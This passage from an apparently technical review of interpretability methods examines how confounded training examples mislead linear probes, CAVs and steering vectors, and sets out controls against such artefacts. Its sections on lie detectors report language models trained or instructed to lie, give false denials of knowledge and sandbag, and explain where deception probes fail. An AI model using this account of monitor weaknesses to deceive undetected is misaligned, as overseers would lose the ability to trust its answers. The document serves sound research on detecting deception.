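Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it gave the false answer in every test conversation with a rival. In these conversations, a probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for the true bit, and so 0.994 for the answer the game requires. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the true bit. A low score is therefore not evidence that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. But the second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from separating the true bit from the required answer. The second probe may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt.

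In the same game, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were trained on examples with differently worded system prompts. Both scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A researcher who retrains the probe for each prompt could mistake this difference for a change in how the model represents truth.

Reversing the probe's output would help only if the researcher already knew which conversations needed it, because the reversed probe would be wrong about allies.

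A reversed score can also come from the wording of the answers. In one dataset of Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies are such denials. Al Zami and colleagues calculate that treating every denial as a lie gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Treating every denial as honest would therefore give 0.084. The benchmark's standard probe scored 0.12 at layer 20, so it may do little more than rate denials as honest. A probe trained in the same way on the model's middle layer separated lies from honest answers well, but it could also be responding to the wording.

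### Types of truth and lying

Ying and colleagues tested how well a probe for one type of truth works on other types. They generated about 1,200 statements for each of four types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical and fictional. They added 4,000 examples of ethical and unethical behaviour from an existing dataset. They also collected answers that a model changed to agree with a user (sycophantic lies), and statements made after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. In this last set, which they call expectation-inverted, true statements count as lies because they go against what the user expects.

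They trained logistic regression probes on averaged activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. Their main transfer results were:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | Above 0.95 |
| One of the five truth types | The other four | High |
| The five truth types | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
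| All sets together | Each set | About as high as the best single-set probe |

A probe trained on fictional facts also worked on logical ones, so changing the topic did little harm by itself. The low score of 0.28 is partly due to the labels. In the expectation-inverted set, a probe that detects only whether a statement is true learns to label true statements as lies, so it would score near 0 on ordinary statements. A probe that detects only whether a statement fits the user's expectations would score near 1 on them, because people normally expect true statements. A probe that used both equally would score about 0.5, because the two would cancel out. The score of 0.28 suggests that the probe uses both but relies more on truth.

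Probes for different sets can look more different than they are. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations explained 98%:

weighted similarity = wA · ΣwB ÷ √((wA · ΣwA)(wB · ΣwB))

Suppose two probes have the weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the first number in the activations has a variance of 1 while the second has a variance of 0.0001. The ordinary similarity is (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, which suggests the probes are almost opposite. The weighted similarity is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) = 0.98, because the second number barely varies and so hardly affects either probe's output. This effect might partly explain the low similarities between CAVs from ADE20k and Pascal. The weighted similarity cannot predict how a probe will do on a new kind of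 lie, because it needs a second probe trained on that kind.

The same examples can also give different results after the model is trained further. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the version trained for chat.

### More varied styles

Kumar tested whether variety in the training examples makes a probe more reliable. Probes trained on plain honest and deceptive answers had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on similar answers. When the models wrote in eight other styles, such as poetic, sarcastic or childlike, the average fell to 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 in the 27-billion-parameter model. When Kumar added examples in four of these styles to the training data, the average on the other four was 0.979 in the smaller model and 0.983 in the larger one.

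Most of the larger model's rise in score, from 0.485 to 0.983, came with a change of layer. At the layer Kumar used for this experiment, the probe trained without the added styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four test styles. Adding the styles raised the average by about 0.06, with the largest gain on sarcastic answers, from 0.793 to 0.932. Kumar chose the new layer while training with the added styles, so the styled examples may also have helped indirectly.

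The added styles also do not remove the main confound, because every deceptive example still follows an instruction to deceive. On harder datasets, without added styles, the instruction-based probe in the 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on answers that contradict the model's beliefs. The probe in the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.753 on the second dataset. Kumar did not report whether added styles improve these scores.

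### Restricting the directions a probe can use

Another approach keeps the same training examples but limits what the probe can learn from them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They represented the activations by 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and searched for a small subset that made the probe work on the new data.

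| Components available to the probe | Report on insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components that a language model judged likely to generalise | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Best components according to labelled test data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

In every row, the probe learned its weights only from role-play examples. These examples therefore had enough information for a more general probe, but unrestricted training gave too much weight to other features. The last row shows an upper limit, not a usable method, because the search requires labelled examples of the new kind of deception. The method in the middle row requires no such examples, but it produced only a small gain for sandbagging.

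In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose the directions from a separate set of examples. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, and the default assistant. They averaged the activations for each persona, then trained probes only on activations projected onto the three main directions of variation between personas. These probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes trained on the full activations, though some did worse on new examples from their own training dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

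The choice of personas can therefore bias the result too. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the direction for Llama-3.3-70B by taking the difference between the average deceptive and honest personas. This direction scored 0.148 on the false denials of knowledge, perhaps because the deceptive personas lie by controlling what they disclose rather than by claiming ignorance. Adding ten personas who deny knowledge, lack it or state it plainly raised the score, but mainly because the new direction responded to the words of a denial. When they compared only identically worded answers, the new direction did no better on Llama than random directions.

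They then built a direction from examples with fixed wording, inserting the same denials after 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 that nobody could answer. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth. The questions still differed, and a text classifier could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time. A second set with more closely matched questions reduced this to 86% and also gave good results.

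### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It is usually the average difference in activations between paired texts with and without the behaviour, so it depends on examples in the same way as a pattern-based CAV.

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that steering vectors pick up accidental features of the example pairs used to build them. In multiple-choice examples, some vectors worked better when the desired answer was option A and others when it was option B. These biases often explained much of the variation in steering's effect across inputs. In many datasets, steering moved the model away from the desired behaviour on almost half of the inputs.

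The format of the examples may matter less on average. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors from several types of prompt had similar average effects, but vectors from every type moved 29–43% of the inputs the wrong way. Steering was more reliable when the pairs differed in similar directions, which a researcher can check before using the vector.

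*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tests how many pairs a vector needs by comparing vectors computed from 15 to 150 pairs with one computed from all 500. Some similarity is guaranteed because the smaller sets are part of the full set. Even if the pairs had no direction in common, a vector from 150 of them would have a cosine similarity of about √(150/500) = 0.55 with the full one. As with CAVs, the comparison also cannot reveal a bias that all the pairs share.

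### What the failures show about deception

The failed transfers could mean that models have no general direction for truth or deception, that the training examples were too narrow, or that "deception" covers several different things. The main studies are hard to compare directly because they use different models, tests and definitions of a lie.

| Study | Models | Main training examples | Main test | What counts as dishonest |
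|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Klinski and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, two Gemma models | Ten different sets | Personas who reject facts | Contradicting the default assistant |
| Ying and colleagues | Mainly Llama-3.3-70B | Types of truth and lying | The other types | A false statement, or a true one when the user expects a false one |
| Kumar | Four Gemma 3 models | Honest and deceptive instructions | New styles and datasets | In the main dataset, following an instruction to deceive |
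| Yoo and Skapars | Llama-3.1-8B | Role-play | Insider trading and sandbagging | A judgement by another language model |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Four models, including Llama-3.3-70B | Honest and deceptive personas | Liars' Bench | Contradicting what the model says without pressure |

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the sets together and take its success as evidence for a general direction. But one direction can separate the classes in every set even if the sets have nothing in common. Suppose three kinds of lie each change a different number in the activation. The direction (1, 1, 1) detects all three, but a probe trained on two of them might learn (1, 1, 0) and would then score 0.5 on the third. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. In a small Llama model, steering along the general direction made correct answers slightly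 less likely relative to incorrect ones, while steering along most of the specific directions had the opposite effect.

A better test is to leave one kind of lie out of the training data and then test the probes on it. Al Zami and colleagues did this with Llama-3.3-70B, and the probes averaged about 0.92 on the left-out datasets, excluding false denials of knowledge. These kinds of lie therefore share something the probes can detect, though it could be a confound.

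Good evidence suggests that narrow examples caused some of the failures. Adding instructions to answer wrongly fixed the Marks/Bürger Lie probe in the same model and on the same tests, and Yoo and Skapars got much better transfer from the same role-play examples. Both results require the model to have a direction that works across those datasets.

But broader examples don't determine what the probe should detect. Suppose a model has to pretend to be dishonest and says that Paris is in Spain. Von Klinski and colleagues would call this a lie because it contradicts the default assistant's beliefs. Ying and colleagues would count it as honest because the user expects a false statement. No probe can satisfy both definitions, even if the model represents both properties perfectly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also supports using separate probes. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception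 raised the AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. The probe for each type was chosen using the test results, which exaggerates the gain. But on synthetic data, probes matched in advance to a known type of deception often beat the baseline too.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need examples in which factual truth, the user's expectations, the instructions and the wording all vary independently. They could then train one probe for truth and another for expectations, each on as many examples as a narrow probe, and test the probes on a kind of lie absent from their training data. If the truth probe succeeds where the narrow one fails, the earlier examples were too narrow. If the truth probe fails but a probe trained on the new kind of lie succeeds, the model probably has no general linear direction for truth that covers such lies. If the truth and expectation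 probes each predict their own labels accurately but give different results for cases like the false statement about Paris, the model represents at least two of the things that people call deception.

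## Controls that detect an artefact of the examples

To test whether the examples caused a result, a researcher can change them while keeping the network the same, or run the same analysis on data that cannot contain the concept. Each control detects some artefacts and misses others.

### Why accuracy and significance are not enough

Testing a probe on images held out of its training cannot reveal a confound that the held-out and training images share. If grass appears in 90% of striped images and 10% of the others in both sets, a probe that detects only grass is about 90% accurate on both. Its accuracy would fall to 50% only on images where grass is equally common with and without stripes.

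A small p-value does not reveal the problem either. It means that chance alone would rarely produce the result, but the link between grass and stripes in these images is not due to chance. An accuracy of 90% is about 5 standard errors above guessing with 40 held-out images, and about 16 with 400. The larger test gives much stronger evidence that the probe detects something, even though it is still detecting grass.

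### A second collection of concept examples

As a control, a researcher can collect the concept examples again from a different source, preferably with someone else choosing them. The researcher then trains a probe on each collection, tests it on the other, and compares the TCAV scores. If the imbalance in grass (p − q) is 0.8 in the first collection and 0 in the second, the class with the gradient (1, −1.5) scores 0 with the first probe and 1 with the second. Making the same comparison between random halves of each collection shows how much disagreement to expect from chance.

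Ramaswamy and colleagues used a control of this kind when they compared ADE20k and Pascal. Each CAV detected its concept well, but the directions learned from the two datasets for the same concept were almost perpendicular, which they could not have found with one dataset alone.

Disagreement does not show which collection is flawed. If one has striped cloth and the other has striped animals, the network may treat the two kinds of stripes differently. Agreement is also weak evidence if both collections have the same confound, so the second source should differ from the first as much as possible. The main drawback is a second round of collecting and labelling.

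### Varying both sets of examples

TCAV's usual significance test varies only the comparison examples. Suppose the variance of the score is C across concept sets and R across comparison sets. If the researcher combines each of a concept sets with each of b comparison sets, the standard error of the mean score is

standard error = √(C/a + R/b)

This assumes that the two kinds of variation are additive. If some concept sets give unusual scores only with particular comparison sets, the interaction adds a third term, equal to its variance divided by ab.

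Suppose C is 0.04, R is 0.01, there is no interaction and the mean score is 0.62. The table compares three ways of allocating 50 CAVs.

| Design | Standard error | Distance of 0.62 from 0.5, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 concept set with 50 comparison sets, ignoring C | 0.014 | 8.5 |
| The same design, including C | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| 5 concept sets, each with the same 10 comparison sets | 0.095 | 1.3 |
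| 50 concept sets, each with its own comparison set | 0.032 | 3.8 |

With one concept set, the usual test gives overwhelming evidence for an effect that may not appear with other examples of the concept. The crossed design halves the true standard error without requiring extra CAVs. The last design is the most precise, but with 30 photographs per set it needs 1,500 photographs of the concept, while the crossed design needs 150.

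The crossed design also lets the researcher estimate C. Each of the five concept sets is compared with the same ten comparison sets, so without an interaction the concept sets' average scores differ only because of the concept examples, and the variance of these averages estimates C. An estimate from five sets is rough, so a result should be more than the usual 2 standard errors from 0.5 before anyone relies on it.

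The concept sets must contain different photographs. Even then, a confound that they all share remains undetected.

### Crossing the concept with the confound

Researchers have to suspect a particular confound before they can test for it. A quick way to find possible confounds is to look at the images that score highest along the CAV. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this for "car" and found that the top images for a classifier CAV showed whole scenes with roads, vegetation and buildings, while those for a CAV trained on the outlines of cars showed shiny metal parts.

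The researcher then collects images with all four combinations of the concept and the suspected confound. Suppose a probe has the weights (0.6, 0.8) for stripes and grass. Its output is:

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| No stripes | 0.8 | 0 |

Stripes raise the output by 0.6 and grass raises it by 0.8. On the original mixture, where grass appears in 90% of striped images and 10% of others, the AUROC is 0.99. But if the test uses only images that have either stripes or grass but not both, the AUROC is 0, because every grass image gets a higher value than every striped image. Von Klinski and colleagues applied the same idea to language models by testing lie detectors on answers that were true but broke an instruction, or false but followed it.

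A simpler test uses the confound alone. The researcher runs the probe on images without stripes and checks whether it ranks those with grass above those without, which in this example it would do perfectly. The test needs no new concept examples, but it does not show whether the response to grass comes from the examples or from an association the network has learned. Retraining the probe on balanced examples helps separate these explanations, as with the red triangles.

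Both tests miss confounds that nobody suspected. Crossing also quickly requires many more examples, since each additional yes-or-no property doubles the number of combinations to cover. A concept and one confound form four combinations, while a concept and three confounds form 16. Some combinations, such as a zebra crossing in a meadow, are rare or absent in ordinary photographs.

Discarding images from an existing collection until the confound is balanced requires no new photographs but wastes data. With 100 striped and 100 plain images and the proportions above, only 10 striped images lack grass and only 10 plain images have it. Keeping 10 images of each of the four combinations leaves 40 of the 200. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on physical strength. This would discard much of the data from the strongest and weakest people, which reduces statistical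 power and narrows the range of people to whom the result applies.

Discarding data can also bias the result. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found that balancing a confound after data collection made decoding accuracy too high. In their simulations, this happened because balancing tended to remove the cases that were hardest to classify.

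### Minimal pairs and edited inputs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the concept, such as a photograph of a striped shirt and the same photograph with the stripes removed. The background, lighting and shape are the same in both, so they cancel when the researcher subtracts one activation from the other. The researcher then averages the differences over many pairs and compares the resulting direction with the CAV. This comparison can reveal confounds that nobody listed in advance, as long as the edit leaves them unchanged.

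Researchers can also use the same pairs to test directly whether the network uses the concept, by comparing its outputs for the two versions. Pfau and colleagues trained a network to detect cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes, after increasing the contrast of the cancerous tissue. They then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and measured how much the prediction changed. For each pair of images, they checked whether a concept method correctly predicted for which image the network's prediction was more sensitive to contrast. Their own method, RCAV, was right for 92% of the pairs and TCAV for 45%, where guessing would give 50%.

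They conclude that TCAV does no better than chance at explaining single predictions, but the 45% figure comes from an early layer. In the three later layers they tested, TCAV was right for 68–70% of the pairs and RCAV for 83–91%. The edits therefore show a clear advantage for RCAV, but not that TCAV's sensitivities are useless in every layer.

Minimal pairs can also show whether one direction is enough to represent a concept. In a second dataset, Pfau and colleagues replaced the surfaces of pictured clothes with patterns such as spirals and zigzags. In most layers, changing the pattern moved the activations in less consistent directions than changing the contrast had. When the same edit moves the activations of different images in different directions, no single CAV can describe its effect well, however carefully the researcher chooses the examples.

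The main weakness is that an edit may change more than the concept. Removing stripes also removes edges and lowers contrast, and editing software may leave a blurred patch. Replacing the stripes with dots in the second image reduces this problem, because both versions then have a pattern. The output may also stay the same even though the network normally uses stripes, for instance if the zebra's shape alone is enough to produce a near-certain output. Changing only the concept is easy for contrast or colour but hard for concepts such as "dangerous", and each edited pair takes work to make and check.

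### Running the same analysis on other data

An analysis can be wrong even when the design balances the confound. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an experiment on two conditions, A and B. A person sees each condition once in each of four runs, in the order AB in two runs and BA in the other two. Suppose the brain does not distinguish A from B, but the reading is always 10 for the first trial of a run and 20 for the second. Both conditions average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference.

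A decoder that is trained on three runs and tested on the fourth gets every trial wrong, for an accuracy of 0% instead of the expected 50%. When an AB run is left out, the training data contain one AB run and two BA runs. The average reading in training is 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B, so the decoder learns that a high reading means A. In the run left out, A has a reading of 10 and B has 20, so the decoder mislabels both. The same happens when any other run is left out.

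A researcher who looks for the cause by comparing reaction times in A and B with a t-test will find no difference if reaction times also depend only on trial order. Görgen and colleagues recommend taking the analysis used for the brain data and applying it unchanged to the design variables, to other measurements such as reaction times, and to random numbers. In this example, the trial number gives an accuracy of 0%, which identifies the problem. The run number gives 50%, random numbers average 50%, and the condition itself gives 100%, which confirms that the analysis can detect a real difference.

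The researcher can test a remedy in the same way. Leaving out one AB run and one BA run together gives exactly 50%. Choosing the order at random gives 50% on average across experiments, but any single experiment gives 0%, 75% or 100%.

For this control, the researcher replaces each image's activation with a 1 if the image shows grass and a 0 if it doesn't, then trains and tests a probe as usual. With the proportions above, the accuracy is 90% without any network. If the real activations give 91%, grass could explain almost all of the probe's accuracy. The same control can be used for brightness, file size, the website an image came from or the length of a sentence. It takes little work and can be done before recording any activations. It can show that a confound could produce the accuracy, but not that the probe relies on it, and it misses properties that nobody recorded.

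Random numbers can also reveal faults that don't come from a named confound. In a second example from Görgen and colleagues, people pressed a button 12 times per run with the left hand and 3 times with the right. The analysis averaged each hand's responses, and an average of 3 readings has four times the variance of an average of 12. A linear classifier can use this difference to score above chance. Suppose one condition's values lie close to zero and the other's are spread widely on both sides. A boundary just beside the narrow group puts all of that group and half of the other on the correct side, which gives an accuracy of 75%. In the experiment, the classifier appeared to find information about the hand across large parts of the brain within two seconds of the button press, which is too early for the blood-flow signal. With 12 presses for each hand, no early effect remained significant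 after correction for multiple tests.

Deception probes could also detect answer length instead of deception. If honest answers are longer than lies and the researcher averages activations over all the tokens of each answer, the averages for honest answers may vary less. Replacing each token's activation with a random vector, then training the probe on the new averages, would show how much accuracy this difference can create.

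### Removing a confound by regression

Some researchers try to remove a known confound from the activations instead of balancing it in the examples. They fit each number in the activation as a linear function of the confound and keep what is left:

cleaned activation = activation − (constant + slope × confound)

*Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* does this for eight variables, including the average brightness of the display, before decoding magnetic recordings of brain activity. If a probe is still accurate after this step, the linear effect of the confound cannot explain its accuracy.

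Fitting the regression to the whole dataset can push the classifier's accuracy below chance. Take the extreme case where every striped image shows grass and no plain image does. Regressing out grass then leaves both groups with an average of zero. Suppose there are two images of each kind, and the remaining values are 1 and −1 in each group. The researcher trains on one image of each kind and tests on the other two. If the striped test image has the value 1 and the plain one −1, then the striped training image has −1 and the plain one 1. The classifier learns that a low value means stripes and gets both test images wrong. Over the four possible splits, it gets everything wrong in two and can only guess in the other two, so its average accuracy is 25%.

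Snoek and colleagues found this bias in simulations and when they tried to predict people's sex from brain scans while controlling for brain size. The bias disappeared when they repeated the regression within each round of training and testing. *Family lexicon*, which uses language models to predict brain responses to the names of people and places, controls for the length of personally familiar names in this way, fitting the regression to the training data and applying the same constants and slopes to the test data.

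Correct fitting leaves two other problems. Regression can remove part of the concept along with the confound. With grass in 90% of striped images and 10% of others, an activation that responds only to stripes has an average difference of 1 between the two equal-sized groups. After regression on grass, the difference is

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

because grass partly predicts stripes. A noisy activation could now fail to show a concept that the network represents. A fall to chance accuracy therefore does not prove that the probe relied on grass.

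Regression also removes only the kind of relationship that the researcher fits. Suppose all the striped images have medium brightness, while half of the plain ones are dark and half are bright. Average brightness is the same in both groups, so a linear regression on brightness removes none of the difference between them. A number in the activation that is high for both dark and bright images but low for medium ones would still separate the groups perfectly. Regression needs no new examples, but balanced examples are safer when the researcher can get them.

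### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well by memorising its examples, especially if it is more flexible than a linear classifier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving the probe labels that have no meaning. They studied ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

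selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three probes identify parts of speech almost equally well, but the largest one could have done so mostly by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to recognise from the first layer.

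Random labels must be assigned to something that recurs in the test data. If the researcher shuffles the labels of individual photographs, a probe can only guess the labels of new ones, so the control accuracy is about 50% however much the probe has memorised. Kilgallen and colleagues avoided this problem in their EEG study by giving arbitrary labels to pictures that each appeared many times.

Low selectivity can come from the network's representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that prompts the language model itself for the answer. The probe reached 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper explains that the representation may still be useful for the control task even though the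 labels are random. A representation that identifies each word clearly makes the random tags easier to learn.

High selectivity does not rule out a confound, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far when it states that high selectivity indicates the representation genuinely encodes the property. A probe that detects only grass scores 90% on the stripe labels and about 50% on random ones. Its selectivity is about 40 points, even though it has learned nothing about stripes.

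A control task can detect a known confound if its labels stay correlated with that confound. The researcher shuffles the labels separately among the images with grass and among those without, rather than across all the images. Grass still predicts the shuffled labels 90% of the time, so a probe that detects only grass scores 90% on both tasks and has a selectivity of zero.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the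 shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore cannot explain the probes' success, but some other difference between states at the same position could.

Control tasks need no new examples, only more training runs. For confounds, they depend on the researcher having recorded the right property.

### Untrained networks, unrelated classes and synthetic data

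Researchers can also repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. Even random layers pass on information about brightness, colour and texture. If a probe for stripes scores 90% on the trained network and 85% on the untrained one, most of its success does not depend on anything the network learned. This often points to a simple visual difference between the example sets. But this control would probably not reveal a difference such as grass in the striped images if the network represents grass clearly only after training.

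An untrained network has not learned to use any concept, so every significant TCAV score in it is a false positive. Pfau and colleagues point out that CAVs are often less accurate in untrained networks, and that a low false positive rate there may not hold in the trained network. They preferred to use the unrelated classes described earlier, aprons and sharks. To avoid choosing convenient cases, they took the first apparently unrelated class in ImageNet's list.

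In this control, much of RCAV's advantage over TCAV came from its permutation test. For sharks, replacing that test with a t-test raised RCAV's uncorrected false positive rate from 13% to 93%. Using the permutation test with TCAV's measure of sensitivity lowered TCAV's rate from 100% to 60%, so the test alone does not fix TCAV.

Synthetic data let the researcher decide which concepts matter. In Elements, for example, a network cannot identify striped triangles accurately without using both stripes and triangles, so a method that gives "striped" a low score for that class has erased a real effect. The researcher can also build a suspected confound into the synthetic examples and see whether it creates a false effect. According to Nicolson and colleagues, Elements takes 0.004 seconds to generate an image, compared with 4 seconds for the older CLEVR dataset, so training another network takes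 longer than generating the images. Success on synthetic data shows that a method can work, but the photographs in the real study may contain a confound that the synthetic images lack.

### Repeating the analysis in other layers

A TCAV score describes one layer, so Nicolson and colleagues recommend calculating it in several. They measure the agreement between layers by counting how many have a score above the average for random CAVs:

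layer consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the random average − 0.5)|

With four layers, consistency is 1 if all four are on the same side of the random average, 0.5 if three are, and 0 if they split evenly. Mean consistency was 0.841 in Elements and 0.868 for 16 concepts and 6 classes in an ImageNet network. But 23% of the cases in Elements and 14% in ImageNet had a consistency of 0.5 or less. In those cases, a researcher who tested only one layer could easily have reached a different conclusion by choosing another.

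Probe accuracy did not identify the right layer. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, "cross" appeared to raise the output in one layer and lower it in the next one tested, although the shape probes were more than 93% accurate in every layer. In the ImageNet network, probes for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested, but TCAV scores in the penultimate layer differed greatly from those in earlier layers. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found several late layers in which "dog" did not clearly raise the output for dog breeds.

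Scores from CAVs in different layers can disagree without either being wrong. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two such CAVs can have exactly the same effect for every input only if the calculation between their layers is a linear function plus a function that repeats at regular steps along the CAV, which is unlikely in real networks. The CAVs therefore test somewhat different directions even when they are named after the same concept.

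Agreement between layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because every layer receives the same examples. One confound can therefore raise the score in all of them, as it may have done in the melanoma study. Testing more layers takes only computing time, but it cannot replace testing with new examples.

### Choosing and reporting the controls

The table shows which artefacts each control can detect. "Partly" means the control works only in some cases, or reveals a problem without identifying its cause.

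| Control | Chance in the concept examples | Suspected confound | Unsuspected confound | Memorised examples | Faulty analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the same source | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Several concept sets from the same source | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A second, independent source | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| All four combinations of concept and confound | No | Yes | No | No | No |
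| The confound alone | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Minimal pairs | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| The same analysis on the confound's labels | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The same analysis on random numbers | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Control task with random labels | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Control task with labels shuffled within the confound | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Untrained network | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
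| Synthetic data with known truth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Changing the concept in the input and comparing outputs | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Other layers | No | No | No | No | No |

Only three kinds of control can reveal an unsuspected confound: examples from new sources, edited inputs and, for simple visual properties, untrained networks. A study that claims more than "this probe separates these examples" should include at least one of the first two.

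The checks that take the least work should come first. Before recording any activations, the researcher should state the claim, list possible confounds and count how often each appears in both sets of examples. Running the planned analysis on those counts and on random numbers will show whether the design needs to change. The researcher can then balance or cross the most serious confounds, and set aside a second source of examples until the method is final.

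After training the probe, the researcher looks at the images it ranks highest and tests it on each suspected confound alone. A newly suspected confound may require better examples. Once the examples are settled, the researcher can calculate scores for several concept sets, comparison sets and layers, and then use the second source. If the claim is that the network uses the concept, the last step is to change the concept in the input and observe the output.

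Readers can judge the result only if the report of the study states these facts about the examples:

- where the concept examples came from, who chose them and by what rule, including any search terms and the number of examples rejected
- what the comparison examples were and roughly how many of them also showed the concept
- the number of examples in each set, the number of separate sets and any overlap between them
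- how often each suspected confound appeared in the concept examples and in the comparison examples
- whether the same picture, person, question or prompt appeared in both training and test data
- any editing, cropping, flipping, matching or regression, and whether the researcher fitted it to the training data alone
- the score for every concept set and layer tested, including results that were not significant
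- which controls the researcher ran, what they found and which confounds remain untested
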